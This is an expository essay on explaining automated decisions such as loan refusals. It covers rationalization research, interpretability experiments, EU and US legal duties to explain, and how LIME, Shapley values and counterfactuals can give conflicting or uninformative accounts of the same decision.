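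The starting odds also matter. If audits show that 95% of the bank's refusals are sound, a listener should be 95% confident about this one before hearing the plausible reason, which adds only about half a percentage point.

The same formula applies to whether the stated reason was the real cause of the decision. The ratio then compares how often people give a plausible reason when it is the real one with how often they do so when it isn't. Real and invented reasons sounded much alike in the choice-blindness experiments, so this ratio may also be close to 1.

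### What justifications are still good for

Even if a plausible reason proves little, institutions may still be right to give reasons. The calculation above assumes that listeners can only judge how plausible a reason sounds, but they can often do more than that.

People given a reason can check its facts. If the bank says that an applicant missed six payments, her statements will show whether she did. Suppose that checking exposes so many false reasons that only 40% of unsound decisions still have a plausible one, while sound decisions are unaffected. A reason that passes the check then raises confidence that the decision is sound from 50% to about 70%. People can also check the reasoning. Someone who understands the selection task can find the error in an argument for the wrong cards, however confident its author is.

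But checking facts doesn't reveal whether someone has chosen them selectively. The British officers did learn caution from their defeats, and Fischhoff's students disagreed about how much this mattered. An employer who praises a candidate's education may be right about the degree.

A justification can also commit the person who gives it. If a bank says that it refuses anyone whose accounts are less than two years old on average, it can't easily approve the next such applicant without explaining the exception or admitting that this wasn't its rule. So it has some incentive to state a rule it is willing to follow. "Your debt is too high" commits the bank to much less, because that reason doesn't specify a limit. And even a precise rule constrains the bank only if someone compares its decisions. Otherwise the bank can cite account age to one applicant and income to the next.

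The psychologist Fiery Cushman has made a more ambitious defense, arguing that rationalization is itself rational. On Cushman's view, much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which can contain useful information that people don't consciously have. By inventing beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible, they can recover some of that information and use it in later reasoning. A loan officer might turn down an application because it makes her uneasy, and afterwards say the reason was that the dates on two documents don't match. Even if the dates played no part in her unease, she now has a rule she can apply to other applications and test.

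But this depends on how good her original impulse was. If she was uneasy because of the applicant's accent, she may end up with a spurious rule about dates. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) models mathematically how justifying a past mistake can lead to further mistakes. In its main example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game, and on the day there is a snowstorm. Seeing the game is worth $180 to him, and driving through the snow is as bad as losing $200. He is down $100 if he stays home and $120 if he goes (180 − 200 − 100 = −120), so he should stay home.

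In the model, however, Bob also wants his past choice to look right. He gives this wish a weight of γ, between 0 and 1, and his actual interests a weight of 1 − γ. If he stays home, buying the ticket was a mistake whatever he tells himself, and his overall score is −100. If he goes, he can persuade himself that he loves basketball enough for the game to be worth $300, which would justify both the ticket and the drive. He then has nothing to regret, and his score is −120 × (1 − γ). This is better than −100 whenever γ is greater than one sixth, so even a modest wish to justify himself is enough to make him go.

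Eyster and colleagues then replace the ticket with a financial contract that has the same payoffs. Bob pays $100 for it, and using it during a snowstorm would cost him another $20. He lets it expire because he can't plausibly persuade himself that he likes losing money. In this model, people make things worse for themselves only when a plausible justification is available, which is also when a justification is least useful as evidence.

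This is a theory illustrated with examples, so it can't show how often justification does harm. One is a real case from 1978, when a senior leader of the Irish Republican Army said that its violence had achieved almost nothing, but that it couldn't stop and admit that people had died for nothing. The firefighter experiments also give the worry some support, since writing an explanation strengthened a belief that had no evidence behind it. Cushman may still be right about people whose habits and instincts are good, but someone inventing a justification often can't tell whether their own are good.

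A justification that helps a bank be consistent may still not help the applicant. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that a reason counts as a practical explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the listener act in a more informed way and is at least approximately true. The bank can adopt a clear rule after refusing her and apply it faithfully from then on, although the rule may not be even approximately the reason it refused her.

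Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have proposed that people reason mainly to argue with one another. In their account, people are lazy and biased when they come up with arguments for their own side but more demanding when they assess other people's. This would explain why people working alone can justify whatever outcome they are given, and it suggests that their justifications should improve when someone who disagrees can challenge them. In a court, for example, both sides can see the evidence and dispute the other's interpretation. A refused loan applicant, however, usually receives a sentence or two from the bank and can't see how it treated anyone else.

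## Explanations too technical for the people who receive them

A refused applicant who gets only a sentence or two of explanation might ask the bank for everything behind the decision. If the bank's model is a neural network with a million weights, the bank could print them all, along with her file and instructions for combining the two. A programmer could use the printout to reproduce her refusal exactly. But she would need more than eleven days to read the weights at one per second, and she still wouldn't know why the bank refused her.

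The weights are also hard to interpret. In the simple scoring model, the −1.9 applied to the age of her accounts, but a weight in a neural network usually doesn't apply to any one item in her file. It multiplies an intermediate number that the network has computed from many features, and the result feeds into further calculations. She can't check whether a weight of 0.0317 is right, because it doesn't correspond to any fact about her, and she can't change it. The printout fully explains how the computer got from her file to a refusal, but it doesn't show which facts about her made the difference.

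People also can't reason about many things at once. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be complex if the reader already knows it. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as three American agencies, the CIA, FBI and NSA. So an explanation that overwhelms a loan applicant may be manageable for an engineer who recognizes its parts.

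### What a shorter account leaves out

An explanation that is too technical can be shortened, but only by leaving out something the model used. Suppose the bank's new model deducts 1.9 points for a recently opened account, but only 0.5 if the applicant has been in the same job for at least five years. The applicant has been in hers for four years and ten months. Her total is −0.4, as before, and the bank refuses her. With the smaller deduction, her total would be +1.0.

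"Your accounts are too new" is now a true and readable explanation, but it is bad advice, because she might wait years for her accounts to age when she would pass in two months. The bank could add the rule about jobs, which is worth doing here even though it makes the sentence longer and gives her a condition to keep in mind. But a neural network can contain thousands of such conditions, and most of them will make no difference to her.

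Whoever writes the explanation therefore has to choose what to leave out, and the best choice depends on what the applicant wants to do. If she plans to reapply, the five-year threshold is the most useful fact in the model. If she suspects discrimination, she may care more about whether a break to look after a child restarts the count.

Shorter explanations aren't always easier to understand. Lage and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied how truthful and complete a recommendation system's explanations were. Completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked. Other researchers have found that people sometimes understand larger models better than smaller ones.

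### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with a model's help.

Within each experiment, everyone who had a model saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, and only the presentation of the model varied. Some people saw its formula, with a weight for each feature, and others saw only the prediction. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed its prediction for each of twelve new apartments,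 saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

The last apartment was chosen to make the model fail. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of whether anyone would want so many, so its prediction was much too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so the formula improved *simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-feature model, although on average they would have done better by accepting its prices. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who had seen a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who hadn't.

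The second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices for ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only when they went back over the data, so it is less certain than the results of the tests they had planned.

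In the third experiment, the 1,000 participants estimated the price of every apartment before they learned that there was a model, and could then revise their estimates. To measure how far people moved towards the model, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided each person's revision by the gap between their first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and ends at $1.2 million scores 0.5. The scores were similar whether people saw the two-feature formula or only the predictions of the eight-feature model. This time, seeing a formula didn't make people any worse at correcting the mistake.

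One possible reason is that people who had already priced the apartment had noticed its odd layout, while the formula had distracted people in the earlier experiments from it. The fourth experiment tested this on 800 people, some of whom saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the message, once again people shown the formula corrected the model less than people who weren't, but there was no significant difference among those who did see it.

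Information overload fits the results better than the other possible explanation, which is that guessing the model's prediction first may have influenced participants' own predictions. In the first two experiments, participants with the formula guessed well, so they already had an inflated number in mind when they gave their own. But the formula still did harm in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. Nobody measured what participants were paying attention to, however, so the evidence for information overload is indirect.

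These results come from one pricing task, with participants who were neither estate agents nor data scientists. The formula was very useful to the researchers, who designed the trap by reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. That would have been much harder with a model they couldn't read. But they had plenty of time and were looking for a fault. A loan officer with forty files to review is more like the participants, and might be better off with a warning that one applicant's income looks like a typing error than with a full list of weights beside every application.

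### Which details slow people down

The apartment experiments compared only two formulas, so they don't show a designer what to cut first. Lage and colleagues studied this more systematically, using rules by which a fictional machine-learning system chose meals or medicines for aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A typical rule was that an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy when it's raining, should get dairy or vegetables. Participants had to say what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or whether changing one fact about the alien would change that answer.

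The rules varied in length, in how often they repeated the same conditions, and in how many new concepts they contained. A concept was a combination of conditions that was either named and defined or written out wherever it was needed.

New concepts in an explanation slowed people down the most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to reach a correct answer, for a total of about 20 seconds. Longer explanations added around 10 seconds, but this effect was statistically reliable in only one of the two settings. Repetition made no reliable difference.

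People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out. Lage and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because a name makes the rules shorter. They suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. If the same is true of letters from banks, repeating "how much of your credit limit you use" may be better than defining "utilization ratio" and then using that term.

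None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. But accuracy did vary with the type of question, and the hardest of the three tasks was working out whether a changed fact would change the outcome. People answered fewer of these questions correctly, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer on them than on predicting a recommendation. A refused applicant is likely to have a question of this kind, such as "what if I had earned more?", and would have to work out the answer herself if the explanation gave her only the rules.

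The analysis includes only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues think many of those people were rushing through to get paid. But some may have found the rules too hard, in which case the experiments excluded the readers who most needed a simpler explanation.

### Technical detail can also persuade

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) found that people sometimes take the difficulty of an explanation they can't follow as a sign of intelligence. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots moved identically and differed only in what they displayed. One gave reasons in everyday language, another just announced its next move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed a row of unlabeled numbers.

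These numbers were the robot's learned estimates of how much future reward each available action would bring, and the robot chose the action with the highest estimate. But participants didn't know what the numbers stood for or which number went with which action. Even with labels, the numbers wouldn't have shown why one action was better than another.

The participants were 96 students from a university course on AI and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. They ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. The students found the announcing robot easier to understand but ranked the one with the numbers as more intelligent. Several wrote that its numbers would be useful for finding faults, although they couldn't say what the numbers meant. The other group preferred the announcing robot on every quality except intelligence, where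 they had no clear preference. One of them wrote: "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

Overall, people ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. A language system produced those reasons to sound like what a person might have said while making the same moves, so they were plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful to the robot's decision process. The numbers came straight from the decision process, and some people admired them because they were incomprehensible. Neither liking the reasons nor admiring the numbers would help anyone judge whether a robot was about to walk into the lava.

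Ehsan and colleagues measured participants' impressions, and no participant had to rely on a robot, so the rankings may overstate how much people would trust one in practice. The two groups were similar in age and education, but one was recruited from a university course and the other from an online labor market, so AI training may not account for every difference between them.

Psychologists had found something similar with neuroscience. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review of research on how such evidence affects judgments, describes a 2008 study by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues. People with no training in neuroscience read about psychological phenomena, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. Some explanations included neuroscience that was irrelevant to the argument. This addition made the bad explanations more satisfying but had no effect on the good ones. Students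 taking an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience responded the same way.

The bad explanations were circular. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the added neuroscience mostly restated information readers already had in terms of the brain. The same article notes that people also tend to prefer longer explanations, and explanations that add an empty label for what they are supposed to explain.

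In later experiments, people chose directly between a good and a bad explanation. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that they generally picked the good one, unless the bad one mentioned neuroscience and the good one didn't. Any reference to the brain was enough, even without jargon. Experts thought the irrelevant neuroscience made good explanations worse.

The effect isn't universal. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) found that students rated good explanations without superfluous neuroscience highest. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate another well-known claim, that pictures of brains make scientific arguments more convincing. Superfluous technical detail can make a weak explanation more convincing,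 but readers who know the subject may like the explanation less because of it.

If a bank sends applicants a page of decimals, some may give up on reading it, while others may assume the numbers must be right because they are so precise. Asking applicants whether they were satisfied with the explanation wouldn't show whether they had understood it.

### What the law asks for

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them entirely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what counts as meaningful in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

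The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the company had arrived at her score, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The explanation was fairly readable, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that had led the operator to refuse her.

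A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who recommended nearly full disclosure. CK would receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had scored on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, and the company couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which would be a counterfactual explanation.

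The requirement to be concise and intelligible is meant to prevent explanations that are too technical, and the words "actually applied" are meant to exclude readable but false ones. Intelligibility is easier to enforce because anyone can see whether a letter is intelligible, whereas CK could not tell whether it described the real procedure. She noticed a problem only because what the company told her contradicted what had happened to her. The Court of Justice said that the company must explain any difference between the score it had disclosed and the assessment used to refuse her, but it did not adopt the expert's proposal to let her compare her score with other people's.

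Companies often say they can't explain a score without giving away trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this objection has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

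This right applies to fully automated decisions, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a loan officer sign off on each refusal. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses this by giving people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organization bases a significant decision about them on output from certain high-risk AI systems and they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain falls on the organization that uses the system, not the developer, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organizations from agentliability-eu.pages.dev. The article mainly guards against staff justifying a decision afterward without mentioning the system, as when a loan officer who followed a score says only that she found the debt too high.

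Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment makes its position awkward by delaying other parts of the act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the delay partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Holistic AI's copy of the amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which now start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes these as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services.

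Those delayed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that legislators chose not to postpone the article. The delayed sections also require developers to supply the information lenders need for their explanations. If the applicant is right, a lender may have to explain a system's role before the developer has to tell it how the system works.

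In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give the specific, principal reasons when they refuse credit. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation also discourages long lists, stating that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

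The regulation also guards against false reasons that sound better than the true ones. According to its commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. In guidance from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied this to complex algorithms, saying that a lender can't use its model's opacity as an excuse for not explaining a decision, or tick the closest item on a standard form if that wasn't the real reason. The guidance interprets an existing duty, so lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the agency withdrew the guidance.

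American law requires less than the Court of Justice in one respect. According to the commentary, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. A refused applicant could receive an accurate, readable letter that gives "age of accounts" as the reason and still not know how old her accounts would have to be.

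## How explanation methods can support more than one story about a decision

A lender that has to name its principal reasons for a refusal must derive them from its model. Unless the model is a simple scoring formula, the lender usually needs software that runs the model on altered versions of the application and works out how much each feature mattered. LIME and Shapley values are two of the most popular methods. Both require choices that the model doesn't determine, such as whom to compare the applicant with, and different choices can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

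### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A complicated model may behave simply near any one case, just as a short stretch of a winding road is almost straight. LIME looks for a simple model that matches the complicated one in that neighborhood:

1. It breaks the case into parts that people can understand, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
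2. It makes many altered copies of the case, removing a random selection of parts from each.
3. It runs the original model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy an importance that depends on how closely it resembles the original case.
5. It fits a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a sum with one weight for each part. These weights are the explanation.

In the last step, LIME chooses the simple model g that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

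sum over all copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², plus a penalty for complexity

Here f(z) is the original model's output for a copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's output. The importance π(z) equals exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original case. The person running LIME sets σ, which controls how quickly importance falls with distance. The penalty keeps the explanation short, for example by limiting the number of words that can have a weight.

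LIME can reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME can fail. If a model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no simple sum will describe it faithfully. Removing patches from a photograph can't explain a model that calls pictures "retro" because of their sepia tint. They suggest telling the user how well the simple model fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the simple model introduces its own uncertainty.

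### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the cost of a shared service among the people who use it. To explain a decision, one treats the features as the people and the model's output as the cost. The calculation starts from a comparison case, called the *baseline*, and switches its features one at a time to the applicant's values, recording how much the output changes at each step. The changes can depend on the order of the switches, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average for each feature:

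φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and φᵢ is the share that feature i receives. S is each possible set of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in it. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i, and the second is the effect of switching feature i from the baseline's value to the applicant's. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the answer from a sample.

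The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed a popular version called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three requirements: the numbers must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

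The proof applies only after someone has decided how to represent a missing feature. That decision can change the whole explanation, so the proof alone does not settle which explanation is right.

### One refusal and three accounts of it

Suppose a bank's model considers only whether the applicant has a mortgage and whether she has a car loan. Someone with neither loan scores 0. Someone with only one scores 1, perhaps because it shows a record of repayment. Someone with both scores −1. The bank refuses anyone with a negative score, including this applicant, who has both loans.

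The first comparison is between a borrower who has a mortgage and a car loan and someone who has neither. If the mortgage comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the car loan then lowers it from 1 to −1, so the mortgage contributes +1 and the car loan −2. If the car loan comes first, it contributes +1 and the mortgage −2. Each loan's average contribution is (1 − 2) ÷ 2 = −0.5.

If we compare her with someone who has only a mortgage, the mortgage gets zero, because both people have one and it can't account for the difference between them. The car loan takes the score from 1 to −1, so it gets −2. Comparing her with someone who has only a car loan swaps these two values.

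| Baseline | Share of the mortgage | Share of the car loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loan | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Only a mortgage | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Only a car loan | −2 | 0 | −2 |

All three accounts are correct, because each accurately divides the gap between the applicant and a particular other person. But if the bank's letter gave the car loan as the principal reason, she wouldn't learn from it that the bank could have given her mortgage instead.

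The problem remains when the baseline is a group. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, for the usual version of the method, comparing someone with a group gives the same result as comparing them with each member and averaging. Suppose the group is 100 past applicants, of whom 80 had only a mortgage, 10 had only a car loan and 10 had neither. The applicant's car loan then gets a score of −1.65 and her mortgage −0.25. If instead 80 had only a car loan and 10 had only a mortgage, the two scores would swap, even though she and the model were the same.

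LIME has a similar problem with σ. Suppose LIME runs the model on all four combinations of loans. If all four count equally, each loan gets a weight of −0.5. If a copy with one loan removed counts half as much as the original, and a copy with both removed counts a quarter as much, each loan gets −1. As σ shrinks further, both weights approach −2. A weight of −2 correctly describes what would happen if she dropped one loan, since her score would rise from −1 to 1. But the simple model would then predict 3 for someone with neither loan, whose actual score is 0.

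The size of these weights can change which reason ranks first. If the applicant's short job history also lowered her score by a flat 1.2 points, it would be the principal reason at the widest setting of σ and the least important of the three at the narrowest.

Counterfactual explanations also leave a choice of which fact to cite. A bank might truthfully tell a rejected applicant, "Without the car loan, we would have approved you," or say the same about her mortgage. If it mentions only the mortgage, she may not realize that she could pay off the car loan instead, which would probably be much easier.

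### How to leave a feature out

Real models have more features, and there are more ways to fill in missing values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ones: drawing the values at random from the data, drawing them from cases that match the applicant on the features already filled in, or using a model of what causes what.

Random draws can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The applicant's explanation then depends partly on how the model would score such people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe a model with two features that are always equal in the data. Changing the model's output for unequal pairs, which never occur, changes the Shapley values for real cases without changing their predictions.

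Drawing from matching cases avoids this, but it can give credit to features that the model never uses. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example in which the output is y² and a second feature, x, plays no part. The case to explain has x = 5 and y = 5, giving an output of 25. In nearly all the other cases, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, and the average output is about 2.5. Only this case has x = 5, so knowing x is enough to predict 25. As a result, x and y each receive half of the difference of about 22.5.

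Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault in practice. They trained a model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available measurements. The matching method still gave nonzero shares to the other seven. If a bank kept sex out of its model, this kind of explanation could make the model appear to use it.

Someone looking for hidden discrimination might want to know that sex is correlated with the features the model does use. But this correlation is a fact about the data, and an applicant who reads it as a description of the model will be misled.

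### Methods that disagree

A *saliency map* is a heat map that highlights the parts of an image that mattered most for a label. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog. One is supposed to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky, and the other why it might show a transverse flute. The two maps look almost the same, so nearly the same explanation fits two incompatible answers.

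Both maps show which part of the picture the network used, but not how the network used it. Someone who saw only the husky map might well be satisfied, because it highlights the dog. Rudin objects that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem. A single picture can't show how common the problem is, but anyone with the software can test for it by generating the map for a label the model did not predict.

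Different methods can also contradict each other about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal where one method indicated that a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal and another indicated that the bankruptcy had counted against it.

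Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset contained seven features for each of several thousand criminal defendants, and a neural network predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, would rate them as high-risk. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the most important words.

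For images, LIME and a version of SHAP produced very similar rankings of which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. But two methods that scored individual pixels produced practically unrelated rankings, with a correlation of 0.001.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. In the two-loan example, every account was right about something. Nearly all the data scientists said that the numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable, so they looked at the order and direction of the top features. But people who have to act on an explanation need to know which one answers their question. When Krishna and colleagues showed people with relevant experience pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

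*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could be useful if it makes the models easier to describe. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when the methods share a flaw. A bank could also still use a single method and never discover that another would have given a different reason.

### What a number doesn't reveal about the model

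An applicant who sees a negative number beside a feature will probably conclude that less of that feature would help her. This can be wrong even for a model with one feature. Suppose the score is x² − x and the applicant has x = 1, so her score is 0. In the comparison group, half the people have x = 0.9 and half have x = −0.9, and their average score is 0.81. Since x is the only feature, the explanation assigns the whole difference, −0.81, to x. But lowering x to 0.9 would reduce her score to −0.09, and raising it to 1.1 would increase her score to 0.11.

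In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard bell curve. They prove that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under certain conditions on the comparison group. With the group above and n = 2, the sign is wrong about 31% of the time.

Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's number depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case.

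The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the comparison group must include values outside the range she is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior near the applicant with different straight-line behavior elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any number the method might output, there is a model with that number whose score rises as the feature increases, and another with the same number whose score falls. So nobody can tell from the number alone which kind of model they have. More precisely, let *sensitivity* be the chance of detecting a behavior when it is present, and *specificity* the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent, each for the hardest model in the set. Any test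 that uses only the attribution satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so no such test is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

This result describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the models that banks train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature, then changed the feature to check. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

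The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where most attribution methods recover the behavior correctly. It also doesn't directly cover the two-loan model, because its features can't vary continuously.

Günther and colleagues consider a wider range of explanations. They start with all the models the bank might be using and keep those that give the applicant the score she received. An explanation rules out some of these models, and they call it *informative* only if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its models can fit random labels. If the remaining models can still fit any labels, the applicant has learned nothing of substance about how the bank's model treats other cases, including ones very similar to hers.

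They prove that several kinds of explanation are uninformative when the set of possible models is too rich:

- The slope of the model at the applicant's position is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative if both the slope and how fast it changes have known limits.
- Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and informative if the depth has a known limit.
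- Ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative for deep trees and for all continuous functions. They are informative for trees of limited depth, and for functions whose output can't change too quickly, provided that the bank also gives the score at the counterfactual.
- Rules such as "people with an income above this level and a debt below that one usually get the same decision" are uninformative for deep trees if they have any exceptions, and informative if they have none.

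These proofs assume numerical features that vary continuously and explanations computed without error. They cover a single explanation, but Günther and colleagues note that several uninformative explanations together are still uninformative. The proofs don't measure how much an informative explanation reveals or show how simple a model must be for the explanation to be useful in practice.

Shapley values can be correct and still uninformative. If a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, each Shapley value is exactly that feature's contribution minus its average. But if the contributions can be arbitrarily complicated functions, the bank could correctly tell an applicant that the age of her accounts lowered her score by 1.9 points, and she still couldn't work out what her score would have been if her accounts were one month older.

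Günther and colleagues argue that an explanation of a single decision should be judged partly by what it reveals about the model's behavior on other inputs, not only by how it describes that decision, because every practical method examines the model on other inputs too. This seems right for an applicant who wants to reapply, because her case will be slightly different by then. It is less convincing if she only wants to know what happened. They also doubt that current methods are suitable for the explanations required by Article 86 of the EU's AI Act unless developers supply extra information, such as a guarantee that the explanation stays nearly the same for similar applicants.

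A dishonest provider can also make many explanation tools give misleading explanations, but these proofs apply equally to an honest developer debugging her own model.

### Counterfactuals without cases behind them

A counterfactual can be true of the model and still result from an accident of training. Suppose the bank would approve an applicant if her income were exactly $41,300 and her accounts were exactly 26 months old, but would refuse nearly everyone with slightly different figures. There may be no past borrowers with those figures, but the model produces an answer for every combination, and for this one it happened to be approval.

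Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call such counterfactuals *unjustified* in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. A counterfactual is justified if a series of small changes can turn it into a real training case that the model classified correctly, without the decision ever switching along the way. An unjustified one lies in an isolated region that contains no such case.

They looked for these pockets by generating many artificial cases around each real one. Across five combinations of dataset and model, 29% to 81% of the test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The 81% figure came from data on reoffending, where on average about 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

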